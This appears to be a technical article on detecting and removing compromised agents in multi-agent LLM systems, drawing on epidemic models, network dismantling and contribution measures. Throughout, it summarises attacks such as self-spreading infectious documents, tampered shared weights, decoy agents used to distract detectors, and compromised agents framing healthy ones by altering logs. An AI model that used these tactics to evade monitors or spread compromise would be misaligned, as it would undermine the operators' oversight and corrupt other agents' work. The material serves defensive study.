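Detectors with independent errors are hard to find. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard all used the text encoder SentenceBERT in their experiments. If one of them flags a healthy agent because its writing is unusual, the others may well flag it too.

A detector can wrongly flag every healthy agent when the agents' task changes. Xu and colleagues built AcMAS's prototype from agents that answered commonsense questions, then tested it on agents that used tools, and it flagged all the healthy ones. It still flagged them all after the researchers added 100 healthy runs of the new task to the prototype. The false alarm rate fell to 7% only after they added 300. They estimate that 50–100 runs would be enough if the operator built a new prototype instead of adding to the old one. The software team could have this problem when it switches from writing new features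 to fixing an outage, and running the same detector twice would not reveal the mistake.

Agents built on the same model can also fail together. BlindGuard and XG-Guard look for agents that differ from the group, and Pan and colleagues assume most agents are healthy. If someone has tampered with the weights of the model all ten agents share, they may all misbehave in the same way, and none will stand out. AcMAS helps by comparing agents with past healthy behaviour instead. It worked well with up to half the agents compromised, but got worse beyond that. In synchronised networks, it updates its prototype of healthy behaviour using agents it has just classified as healthy, so the compromised agents it misses can gradually shift the prototype.

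Healthy agents can stand out for ordinary reasons. Miao and colleagues describe a case in which BlindGuard flagged healthy agents that reasoned in an unusual format, and missed compromised agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts. The agents in that case were all answering the same question, whereas in the software team six agents write code, T writes test reports and D writes release notices. A detector that looks for unusual agents might rank T and D as the most suspicious even on a normal day. Comparing coders only with coders, and T and D with their own past work, should reduce this problem.

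Compromised agents could make a healthy agent look compromised. If A1 and A2 are both compromised and repeat the same false claim, a healthy A3 becomes the outlier in its group by disagreeing. A compromised agent that can alter logs could also plant evidence against a healthy one.

Miao and colleagues ran a related experiment in which one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to attract attention while the other compromised agents stayed subtle. After three rounds in a star network, the attack success rate was 17% with BlindGuard, 20% with G-Safeguard and 36% with no defence. Removing the decoy was correct because it was compromised, so the experiment doesn't show how often attackers could get a healthy agent removed.

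A good second check uses a different kind of evidence from the first. If a text-based detector flags A2, the operator can use access records that no agent can edit to see which files A2 opened. If A2 runs on an open model, the operator can also examine its activations. The operator can also quarantine A2 and give it a task with a known answer. Failing the test is stronger evidence that A2 is compromised than passing is that it is safe, because an agent that behaves well on normal tasks may still continue harmful work it inherits.

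### A probability for each agent

A yes-or-no flag does not distinguish an agent just above the threshold from one far above it. The operator needs the probability that each agent is compromised to weigh that risk against what the network would lose by removing the agent.

The calculation is simplest in odds. If 5 of 100 agents are compromised, the odds that a given agent is compromised start at 1 to 19. In the example above, a flag is 18 times as likely for a compromised agent as for a healthy one (90% divided by 5%), so one flag raises the odds to 18 to 19, a probability of 49%. A second independent flag multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 94%. If the detector does not flag an agent, the odds fall to about a tenth of their starting value, and the probability falls from 5% to 0.6%.

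The map can improve the starting probabilities. Suppose the detector flags A2, which raises its probability of being compromised to 49%, and the records show that A2 has written to M since the suspected attack. If infection crosses an edge one time in three, as false claims did in Niu and colleagues' experiment, there is about a 16% chance that A2 has infected M. Combined with the 5% starting probability for every agent, this gives M a probability of about 20% before it is checked. That rises to 82% if the detector then flags M and falls to about 3% if it doesn't. The same flag on B3, which has had no recent contact with A2 or M, would give only 49%.

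Most detector scores need converting before an operator can use them this way. G-Safeguard's probability-like output depends on how common compromised agents were in the training data. If three in eight agents were compromised in training but one in twenty is compromised in the real network, an output of 90% corresponds to about a 44% chance that the agent is compromised. BlindGuard and XG-Guard scores only rank agents. To convert them, an operator can run the detector on a test network with some deliberately compromised agents, count how often each range of scores belongs to one of them, and then adjust for the lower rate expected in the real network.

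That rate is usually a guess, so it makes sense to try several values. If 1% of agents are compromised, an agent flagged once by the example detector has a 15% chance of being compromised. If 20% are compromised, that chance rises to 82%.

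## Ranking agents by their position alone

Early in an incident, an operator may have no evidence against any particular agent. If every agent is equally likely to be compromised, the operator can only use the communication graph to choose which ones to remove. The goal is to limit how far an infection could travel, wherever it starts. Epidemiologists have studied this problem to plan vaccination campaigns, since immunizing a node is the same as removing it from the graph. Physicists have studied it as network dismantling.

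### Removing agents at random

The simplest method ignores the graph. Suppose each infected agent would infect R others, and the operator removes a randomly chosen fraction g of the agents before the infection reaches them. A fraction g of the expected infections then cannot happen, so the reproduction number falls from R to R(1 − g). It drops below 1 when

g > 1 − 1/R.

The operator has to remove more than half of the agents if R is 2, and more than three quarters if R is 4.

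The formula assumes even mixing, meaning that all agents have about the same number of contacts and no group interacts mainly with its own members. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, derived an equivalent formula and tested it in simulations. In their model, infected nodes recover and can be reinfected, much as an agent can be after a reset if the file that infected it is still in use. In a network averaging six neighbours per node, the formula gave a threshold of 36%, and the simulated infection died out at about 38.5%.

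Random immunization works much worse in a scale-free network, where most nodes have few edges and a few have very many. A node with a higher degree, meaning more edges, is more likely to catch an infection and then has more neighbours to pass it to, so the reproduction number grows with the average squared degree divided by the average degree. In the scale-free networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, this ratio keeps rising as the network gets larger, and the share of nodes that random immunization has to cover rises towards 100%. On a map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, immunizing a random quarter of them reduced the level of infection by less than half.

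The same ratio shows how uneven an agent network is: the further it rises above the average degree, the more uneven the network. In the ten-agent software team it is 2.6, close to the average degree of 2.4. In a star of ten agents it is 5, while the average degree is 1.8. Removing an agent at random would work badly in the star, because nine times out of ten it would remove a worker and leave the coordinator running.

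### Choosing well-connected agents

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani got much better results in scale-free networks by immunizing the nodes with the highest degree first. In their simulated scale-free network, immunizing about 16% of the nodes ended the infection. In the more even network, this method did no better than choosing nodes at random, because the best-connected nodes had only a few more edges than the rest. The software team is closer to the more even network, since its highest degree is 3 and P shares that degree with four coders.

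Ranking by degree requires a map. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed a method that does not, called acquaintance immunization:

1. Pick a node at random.
2. Pick one of its neighbours at random.
3. Immunize the neighbour and leave the first node alone.

This works because a node with more neighbours can be reached in more ways. In a star of ten agents, nine of the ten first picks lead to the coordinator, so the method finds it 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. For large scale-free networks, Cohen and colleagues calculated that the method lowers the share of nodes that must be immunized from nearly 100% to about 25%. In *Improving immunization strategies* (2007), Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues give a similar range of 20–25% and note that targeting the best-connected nodes directly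 requires immunizing fewer nodes.

An operator without a usable map could apply the method to message logs by opening a random agent's log and removing one of the agents it recently exchanged messages with. A compromised agent might have altered its log to show different contacts. Cohen and colleagues considered that people might manipulate the method, and suggested sometimes ignoring the named contact and sometimes immunizing a randomly chosen person directly.

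The method can also give odd results in small networks. In the software team, the tester, T, has only two neighbours but ties with A2 and B2 as the most likely pick (13% each). This happens because D has no neighbour to name except T. The method would pick P 12% of the time, barely more often than a random choice would. Operators who have a map of the network should therefore use the map to choose. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) concludes that immunization works better the more it draws on knowledge of the whole network, and counts betweenness among the most effective criteria.

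### What the largest eigenvalue adds

Degree and betweenness describe single agents, while the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, λ, describes how well the whole graph carries an infection. One can find λ by giving every agent the value 1, then repeatedly replacing each agent's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. The total of these values soon grows by about the same factor at each step, and that factor is λ. In a star, the growth instead alternates between two factors, and λ is their geometric mean.

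If an infected agent infects each neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate δ, the infection dies out when

β/δ < 1/λ.

Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, showed that λ plays this role in a wide range of epidemic models, including models with permanent immunity, temporary immunity and none. Recent work such as *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) starts from the same threshold. For networks of ten agents, it works out as follows:

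| Network | λ | Threshold, 1/λ | Best single removal | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9 | 0.11 | any agent | 8 |
| Star | 3 | 0.33 | the coordinator | 0 |
| Chain | 1.92 | 0.52 | either middle agent | 1.73 |
| Software team | 2.61 | 0.38 | P | 2.34 |

In the fully connected network, all agents have the same position, so it makes no difference which one the operator removes. In the star network, removing the coordinator stops all spread.

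Falling below the threshold is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, at least for small networks. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, studied infections in which each node can be infected only once. Let p be the chance that an infected node infects a given neighbour before someone cures or disconnects it. They proved that if pλ is below 1, the expected number of infected nodes is at most

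√(n × m) / (1 − pλ),

where n is the size of the network and m is the number of nodes infected at the start. With a million nodes and one initial infection, √(n × m) is 1,000, a tiny share of the network. In the software team, with p at one third, the formula gives a limit of 24 infected agents, which is more than the team has.

Exceeding 1/λ does not guarantee a large outbreak either. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) explains that 1/λ is a lower bound on the true threshold and equals it only in approximate models. In a large ring, for example, λ is 2, so the condition covers only values of p below one half. But Draief and colleagues show that outbreaks there stay small for any p below 1, because the infection can grow only at the two ends of the infected stretch.

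The bound also holds for graphs with one-way edges. In a chain where each agent only sends work forwards, λ is 0, so every infection eventually dies out. But it may first pass through every agent downstream.

Prakash and colleagues recommend immunizing the nodes whose removal lowers λ the most. They warn that ranking by degree misses bridges, which are nodes that join tightly connected groups but have few edges. M is a bridge between the A coders and the B coders. But removing M alone lowers λ only to 2.43, because the two groups can still reach each other through P. Removing A1 lowers it further, to 2.38. The operator can see M's importance only by considering the removal of several agents together.

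### Breaking the network into pieces

Network dismantling measures a removal by the size of the largest connected component left behind, which is the most agents a single infection could reach if it crossed every edge. This worst-case measure doesn't use infection rates, so it is useful when nobody knows how infectious the compromise is.

Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016) prove in *Network dismantling* that finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into small pieces is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. For large networks, researchers therefore use shortcuts, most of which remove nodes one at a time according to a score.

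A static ranking uses scores calculated once, on the intact network. A recalculated ranking updates the scores after every removal, which takes longer but accounts for how each removal changes the importance of the remaining nodes. *Inverse targeting* (2011) describes the recalculated versions of degree and betweenness as very effective.

Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed a score called Collective Influence, which also looks at nodes further away:

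CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × the sum of (kⱼ − 1) over all nodes j exactly ℓ steps from i.

Here kᵢ is the degree of node i, and ℓ is a radius that the user chooses. Subtracting 1 leaves out the edge by which an infection arrives. At radius 0, the score gives the same ranking as degree. At larger radii, a node with few edges can score highly if well-connected nodes surround it. The method removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no large component remains.

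Morone and Makse tested this on a network of Twitter users. Their method broke up the largest connected component, while removing the same number of users by degree or similar measures still left a component containing 30–70% of the network. They explained that the best-connected users tend to be connected to one another, so removing many of them is partly redundant. They also argued that "weak nodes", users with few connections, were surprisingly important.

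A year later, Braunstein and colleagues improved on these results by concentrating on loops. A network without loops is a tree, or several trees, and breaking trees into small pieces takes very few removals. Their method has three stages:

1. Remove nodes until no loops remain.
2. Break up any trees that are still too large.
3. Put back nodes whose return would not make the largest component too big.

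In a random network with an average degree of 3.5, this method removed 17.8% of the nodes, compared with 20.6% for Collective Influence and an estimated optimum of 17.5%. In the Twitter network, it removed 3.4%, compared with 5.6% for Collective Influence. Braunstein and colleagues also disagreed that weak nodes were especially important, because they could replace any low-degree node in their solutions with other nodes without removing many more in total.

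Some newer methods learn which nodes to remove. Artime and colleagues describe GDM, a neural network trained on small networks for which researchers found the best way to dismantle them by checking every option, and FINDER, which learns by trial and error. On a corruption network of 309 people, a version of GDM that puts unneeded nodes back needed the fewest removals, about 20. No method was best on every network. In the same review, Collective Influence came first or tied for first on seven of nine biological networks, but other methods did better on many other kinds of network. Some methods also account for some nodes being harder to remove than others, which is usually true of agents.

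The most recent work removes edges instead of nodes. In *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026) score each edge by how much it takes part in loops, remove the highest-scoring edge, recalculate the scores and repeat. In random networks with very different spreads of degrees, the largest component collapsed abruptly at the point where the last loops disappeared. Real networks behaved similarly. An operator working through a long list of cuts may therefore see little change in the largest component until near the end, which is not necessarily a sign that the plan is failing.

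Cutting an edge in an agent network closes a channel but leaves every agent running. In the software team, cutting four channels (P-A1, P-B1, M-A2 and M-B2) leaves three groups of three and one agent on its own. With fewer cuts, at least one group would have more than three agents.

### The best pair in the software team

Stephen Borgatti, who studies social networks, called the question of which set to remove the key-player problem. In one version, an investigator wants to break up the network as much as possible by removing a fixed number of people. Borgatti pointed out that picking the individually most important people can give a poor answer, because two people may be important for the same reason, and removing the second then adds little. Braunstein and colleagues reached the same conclusion for large networks. They found very many nearly optimal sets and judged that it makes more sense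 to rate whole sets than single nodes.

The software team is small enough to check this fully. Removing P alone shrinks the largest component most, to seven agents, and removing T alone is second, leaving eight. But T matters only because it connects D to P, so removing T as well as P still leaves a component of seven. Removing M alone leaves the other nine agents connected, yet P and M are the best pair to remove of the 45 possible.

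| How the operator chooses two agents | Agents removed | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| The two best single removals | P and T | 7, 1 |
| Betweenness, calculated once | P and A1 (or B1) | 6, 2 |
| Lowest λ after both removals | A1 and B1 (or A1 and B2, or A2 and B1) | 5, 3 |
| Collective Influence at radius 1, recalculated, starting with P | P and A2 (or B2) | 4, 2, 2 |
| Betweenness, recalculated | P and M | 3, 3, 2 |
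| Checking every pair | P and M | 3, 3, 2 |

Recalculating betweenness after a removal changes the ranking. On the intact network, P scores 18.5, A1 and B1 score 9.5 each, and M scores 4.5. Once P is gone, all nine shortest paths between an A coder and a B coder run through M, so M scores 9 and A2 scores 8.

Collective Influence does less well. At radius 1, P ties with A1 and B1 for first place, with a score of 2 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 10. If the operator starts with P, the recalculated scores are 6 for A2 and B2 and 4 for M, so the second removal leaves a group of four. Starting with A1 instead ends with a group of five. Removing loops first also has trouble, because taking out A1 and B1 destroys every loop but leaves a chain of five agents, and breaking that chain means removing M as well. The operator can't reverse any of these three removals without creating a group larger than three. Both methods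 were designed for networks with thousands or millions of nodes and few short loops, whereas this team has ten agents and two triangles.

The best of the 120 possible sets of three is P, A2 and B2, which leaves no group larger than two. Collective Influence finds this set, although it chose the wrong pair. M was essential to the best pair but is not in the best three, so it is an example for both sides of the argument about weak nodes. An operator who had already removed P and M could not reduce the largest group below three by removing one more agent.

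The best pair also depends on the goal. Removing A1 and B1 lowers λ to 1.73, while removing P and M leaves two triangles and a λ of 2. To compare the two, suppose the infection starts at a random remaining agent and crosses each edge with a fixed chance. The average number of infected agents, including the first, is then:

| Chance of crossing an edge | After removing P and M | After removing A1 and B1 |
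|---|---|---|
| One in three | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| One in two | 2.06 | 2.08 |
| Certain | 2.75 | 4.25 |

The choice hardly matters for a weakly infectious compromise, but P and M are clearly better for a strongly infectious one. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that read an infected document adopted its content in 69–100% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that keep exchanging infected files are therefore probably closer to the bottom row.

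An operator with a small network should check every set of agents instead of using a shortcut. A network of 30 agents has about 174,000 sets of five or fewer, and a network of 50 has about 2.4 million. An ordinary computer can search all of them in either case. The search can use any measure the operator prefers, including one that counts the work each agent does.

### Which AI agents spread infection

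Ranking agents by position makes most sense if well-connected agents do most of the spreading. The best evidence comes from the 12 larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Each had 30 assistants, and three assistants started with an infected document. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps infected between 1.32 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 2.12 (Kimi-K2.6) others on average.

With even mixing, these reproduction numbers give random-removal thresholds of 24% and 53%, or 8 and 16 of the 30 assistants. Both thresholds are rough because each reproduction number was estimated from about 20 to 25 early infections, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the estimate for Kimi-K2.6.

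Spread was very uneven. Of all infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Assistants infected late had less time to pass the infection on, but this explains only part of the unevenness. Even among those infected by time step 30, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

The assistants that infected the most others seem to have been well connected. The top three directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each had more readers of its documents than any other assistant in its simulation. Two of the three also had a head start because they began with an infected document. The pattern was weakest for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that resisted infection best, where no assistant infected more than three others. Choosing which assistants to remove by position would probably help less there.

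Well-connected assistants were no easier to infect. Among assistants that had at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually caught the infection. Well-connected assistants tended to catch it sooner, mainly because the simulation's schedule gave them earlier and more frequent turns. A high degree therefore suggests that an agent would do more harm if compromised, but it is weak evidence that the agent is compromised.

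Across 36 smaller simulated groups of 3 to 12 assistants, whole-network measures such as average degree and density had almost no correlation with the share of assistants infected (between −0.05 and +0.07). None of these simulations removed an assistant, so they do not show directly how much removing the most widely read ones would help.

Removing an assistant might also come too late. In one simulation with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a document written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Directly or indirectly, it caused 22 of the 30 infections in that run. Stopping its author at step 6 would have left the document in circulation. An operator whose map includes files as nodes can rank them by their number of readers, just like agents. In the software team, removing P and M leaves groups of three only if M's folder is removed too. If A2 and B2 can still use the folder,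 all six coders stay connected.

*Mind Viruses* measured infection one meeting at a time, in chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history afterwards. The first infected agent succeeded in 61% of attempts. Later agents succeeded in 55% if they had saved the infectious text in a file that loads with their instructions at startup, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they then failed to pass it on. Agents that had saved the text in a startup file made up 88% of infected agents, and success rates stayed nearly constant along the chain.

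These rates suggest that an infection can keep growing if each infected agent meets about two others at 55%, or about six at 17%. In the software team, an agent that catches the infection from one of its three neighbours has two left to infect, so at 55% it would infect 1.1 others on average. An agent with two neighbours would infect 0.55. At 55%, the infection would be close to the threshold in the team, where removing one or two agents can decide whether it keeps spreading.

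Another experiment in *Mind Viruses* used a team of six coding agents. Infection often spread widely when the first infected agent could message all the others. It spread much less when that agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest. A betweenness ranking would put this connecting agent first. Part of the drop may not be due to the change in connections, because the researchers had developed the infectious messages in the fully connected team.

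*Mind Viruses* also describes a way to immunize agents while keeping them working. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Many warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to delete the infectious text. An operator can give the warning to every agent at once, without ranking them. The researchers tested it only against ideas that spread through messages, so their results give no reason to expect it to correct tampered weights or an agent that deviates on its own.

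## What removal does to the network's work

Removing P and M splits the ten-agent software team into small groups that an infection can't spread between, but it also stops every release. An operator needs to know about such losses beforehand. They depend on how well the network works with a bad agent in it, with that agent removed, and with a healthy agent in its place.

Suppose each of the six coders finishes two fixes a week, and the team releases all 12. If T is compromised and spoils a quarter of them, the team still releases nine good fixes. Removing T cuts D off from the others, so the team releases nothing, losing nine good fixes a week to stop T from spoiling three. Replacing T with a healthy tester would bring the number of good fixes back to 12. Removal could still be right, since a compromised tester might also leak passwords or infect P.

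Few experiments measure more than one of these quantities. Resilience studies usually leave a bad agent in place, while cost-cutting studies usually remove a healthy one.

### Work with a faulty agent still in place

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the first quantity in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They put one faulty agent at a time into six systems of two to five agents, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The systems wrote code, solved trick maths problems, translated sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes directly into its messages.

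Performance fell on average by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk back and forth as equals, and 23.7% in linear systems, where work passes one way down a chain. The paper's conclusion instead reports drops of 12.1% and 9.2% in hierarchies for the two ways of adding mistakes, and doesn't explain why these differ from the 5.5% figure. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because the top agent sees several answers to the same question and can overrule a bad one. If so, the protection comes from having several agents do the same job. The software team has a planner at the top but only one tester and one deployer, so it would not have this protection against a faulty T or D.

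The comparison is also uneven because both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, whereas one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems only wrote code. Faulty agents lowered performance most on code, by 22.6% compared with 4.7% on translation, so the mix of tasks may have exaggerated the differences between structures.

In two of the systems, Huang and colleagues found that coding scores were lower when the faulty agent handed out tasks than when it carried them out. The score was 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty worker in one system, and 22.0 and 26.8 in the other.

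They also tried two remedies that leave the faulty agent running. One tells every agent to challenge what the others send it, and the other adds an inspector that checks and corrects every message. In a three-agent coding system, a faulty coder lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. An agent that merely makes mistakes may therefore be worth keeping under inspection. Inspecting messages is not enough for a hijacked agent, which can do harm through its tools without writing anything wrong in a message. Because the inspector handles every message, it could also spread an infection widely if someone compromised it.

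### Whether more connections help

Three other studies left bad agents in place, and their results seem to conflict on whether fewer connections make a network safer. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six agents discuss questions for ten rounds. One agent defended a wrong answer throughout, and the researchers scored only the other five. On 153 simple factual statements, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 66.8% in a star network and from 93.5% to 84.2% in a chain. Yu and colleagues concluded that networks with fewer connections are safer.

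*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found instead that resilience generally rises with the number of agents and links. Agents failed at random, each with the same chance of giving a random answer in each of three rounds, and the majority answer won at the end. The experiments varied this chance from 0 to 100% and measured resilience as the average share of its failure-free accuracy that a team kept over that range. Among the networks the method designed for hard maths problems, resilience rose from about 0.81 with ten agents to 0.85 with 20. Tripling the links among ten agents had much less effect, changing resilience from 0.813 to 0.806.

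*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies Byzantine faults, in which a faulty member of a network may send anything to anyone. In classical theory, a network can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. Yet the paper's networks reached the right consensus on 70–90% of maths questions with six of seven agents labelled malicious. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, accuracy depended heavily on the network's shape, with consensus right 80% of the time in a fully connected network and 20% in a chain.

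However, the "malicious" agents were running GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o mini behind the honest agent. If six of the seven agents had always been wrong, at most 14% of the group's first answers could have been right, but in the maths runs 63–71% were. Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones tended to get them wrong. The results suggest that one good agent can correct six weak ones, but they don't show that it could correct six agents trying to sabotage the work.

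| Study | What the bad agents did | Whose answers counted | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One kept arguing for a wrong answer | The five normal agents | Mostly harmful on facts, slightly helpful on maths |
| Zhou and colleagues | Any agent could give a random answer | The majority | Slightly helpful |
| Zheng and colleagues | Six answered with a weaker model | The consensus of all seven | Helpful, especially on safety questions |

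These results make sense if connections carry corrections as well as errors. Random answers come with no argument and rarely agree with one another, so an agent that hears from more agents is more likely to hear the right answer repeated. But more connections also give an agent that argues for the same wrong answer in every round more listeners. The task matters too, because agents can check a maths solution step by step. Even with an attacker arguing against them, Yu and colleagues' agents did best on maths when fully connected, ending at 85.8%. They also rejected prejudiced statements almost every time, whatever the network's shape.

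The attacker's position explains much of the rest. Yu and colleagues' centrality scores match a star with the attacker at the hub and the five outer agents also connected in a ring. In that layout, each outer agent receives messages from the attacker and two normal agents, so a third of its incoming messages come from the attacker. In the fully connected network, each normal agent receives messages from the attacker and four others, so the attacker's share is only a fifth. Accuracy on facts fell to 80.4% in that network, a much smaller drop than in the star, even though it has more connections. Zheng and colleagues found that position had an even larger effect on their safety questions. Consensus in a star was right 90% of the time when the one honest agent was at the centre and 10% when a bad agent was.

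An operator should therefore check how much of each agent's information comes from the suspect agent. In the software team, P supplies one of A1's three channels, but T supplies all of D's information.

### What defences cost in cooperation

An operator who wants to avoid removals might try to make every agent more suspicious instead. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects ordinary work. They simulated a laboratory with seven agents, sent a malicious instruction to one of them, and recorded how often the team avoided the harmful outcome. In a separate test, they asked agents to carry out unusual but harmless requests.

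| Defence | Harm avoided | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning that also tells agents to resist the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing a malicious request | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

These are averages over five OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the models differed widely. The share of the harmless requests that one version of GPT-4o accepted fell from 91.7% to 16.7% when the warning included an instruction to resist. The short warning in *Mind Viruses*, which made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas, could also make them refuse harmless requests, so it makes sense to test a warning on ordinary requests before giving it to a whole network.

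The false memories did not have this drawback, and the better of the two also gave the best protection on average. The weaker one did not help GPT-4o mini, which avoided the harm in 50% of runs with or without it. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting an odd request is only a rough stand-in for working well together. They removed no agents, so their figures describe what the network loses when every agent stays connected.

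### How many agents a team can lose

The most direct evidence on removal comes from researchers trying to save money. A method called AgentPrune cuts links that add little to the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDropout*, also drop agents. Their agents discuss a question over several rounds, and the method learns from 40 practice questions how useful each link is. It then drops the agents with the lowest total link weight from each round, learns the weights again, and cuts the weakest remaining links. These are the average scores over six benchmarks with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024:

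| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent, answering directly | 64.2 |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 65.6 |
| Full team | 65.7 |
| Team after AgentPrune | 66.5 |
| AgentDropout, dropping 20% of agents and links | 68.7 |
| AgentDropout, dropping 80% | 66.0 |

Losing four fifths of the agents in each round did no harm, but the full team was hardly better than one agent that reasoned step by step, so there was very little performance to lose. When Wang and colleagues dropped agents at random and still chose the links carefully, the score was 66.7, again above the full team's. The dropped agents were also healthy, and an agent dropped from one round could return in another.

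Many agent teams may have this much slack. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), only one of several multi-agent workflows beat the benchmark's own baseline overall, by 3.05 points. But teams that divide labour are more fragile. Even in AgentDropout's networks, roles usually matter more than connections. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports that giving agents the roles learned for a different subject usually hurt performance much more than giving them the wrong connections. The exception was a task that required combining facts from several documents, where the wrong connections lowered the score by 5.36 points.

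*Agents that Matter* (2026) compares removing agents with replacing them in the same teams. Removing an agent lowered the success rate in 91% of the 80 cases, and the few gains were at most 1.7 percentage points. In every centralised or hybrid team, removing the orchestrator, which hands out the work, lowered success the most. The drop was 16–34 points, averaged over different combinations of the other agents. Replacing the orchestrator's model with GPT-OSS-120B changed success by only −4 to +3 points, which suggests that these teams needed an orchestrator but that almost any capable model could do the job.

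Removing the coding specialist reduced success more. In two layouts of a team that solved programming problems, removing it lowered success by 62 and 64 points, and replacing its model lowered success in every layout. A replacement also has to be good enough for the role. *NetAgent* (2026) describes a system that detects attacks in network traffic. The agent that carried out the plans could switch to the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B with almost no loss, and the system caught and corrected its extra errors. The planner and the agent that made the final decision were more sensitive to the choice of model.

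Losses were also very uneven in other experiments. *GeoJSON Agents* (2025) reports that removing the planner from a system for analysing maps cut accuracy from 85.7% to as little as 12.9%. The system's worker agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and stronger workers might need less planning. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that removing the web searcher cut the score on a test of general research tasks from 23.0% to 13.3%. Removing the shared memory lowered the score on competition maths by 18.3 points, while removing the coder slightly raised it.

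### Measuring an agent's worth beforehand

An operator can't take these numbers from another team of agents, but can measure them before an incident. The simplest way is a leave-one-out run, in which the operator tests a copy of the full network on a set of past tasks, then repeats the tasks with one agent removed. The drop in score is that agent's leave-one-out value. Measuring every agent in a team of ten takes 11 versions of the network, the full one and ten that are each missing a different agent.

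Agents' results vary from run to run, so an operator needs to test the network on many tasks, both with the agent and without it. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 tasks per version by the usual statistical standards. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number.

Leave-one-out runs undervalue agents when two of them can do the same job. Suppose an urgent fix is worth 12 points to the operator, and it needs D and either A3 or B3. Removing only A3 loses no points because B3 can write the fix, and removing only B3 loses none because A3 can. Both coders therefore get a value of 0, even though removing both loses all 12 points.

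The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles this by imagining that the agents join the team one at a time. Each agent gets credit for what it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A3 adds | B3 adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3, B3, D | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A3, D, B3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B3, A3, D | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B3, D, A3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| D, A3, B3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
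| D, B3, A3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Equivalently, for a team of n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = the sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of agents in group S and v is the value of the work a group can do. The values always add up to what the full team achieves. A negative value marks an agent that makes the team worse on average, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) points out.

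*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared the two measures on 50 medical questions answered by three agents. Exact Shapley values took seven runs per question, one for every possible group of agents, and leave-one-out values took four. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, where 1 means an identical order. The paper also proposed an estimate that needs only one run and traces which agents produced the information in the final answer. Its correlation with the exact Shapley ranking was 0.814.

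The number of groups to score for exact Shapley values doubles with each added agent, but many groups can't produce anything and don't need a run. *HiveMind* (2025) uses this to reduce the groups it runs for a seven-agent system from 128 to 49. If a release in the software team requires P, T, D and at least one coder, only 126 of the 1,024 groups can release anything, and the operator can score the rest as zero.

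The leave-one-out value is better for deciding whether to remove a single agent, because it estimates what the network would lose if that agent left and the others stayed. A3's value of 0 is correct as long as B3 remains. Shapley values are more useful for spotting agents that might become important after others are removed. Neither measures how much the network would lose without a particular pair, which requires a run with both agents removed.

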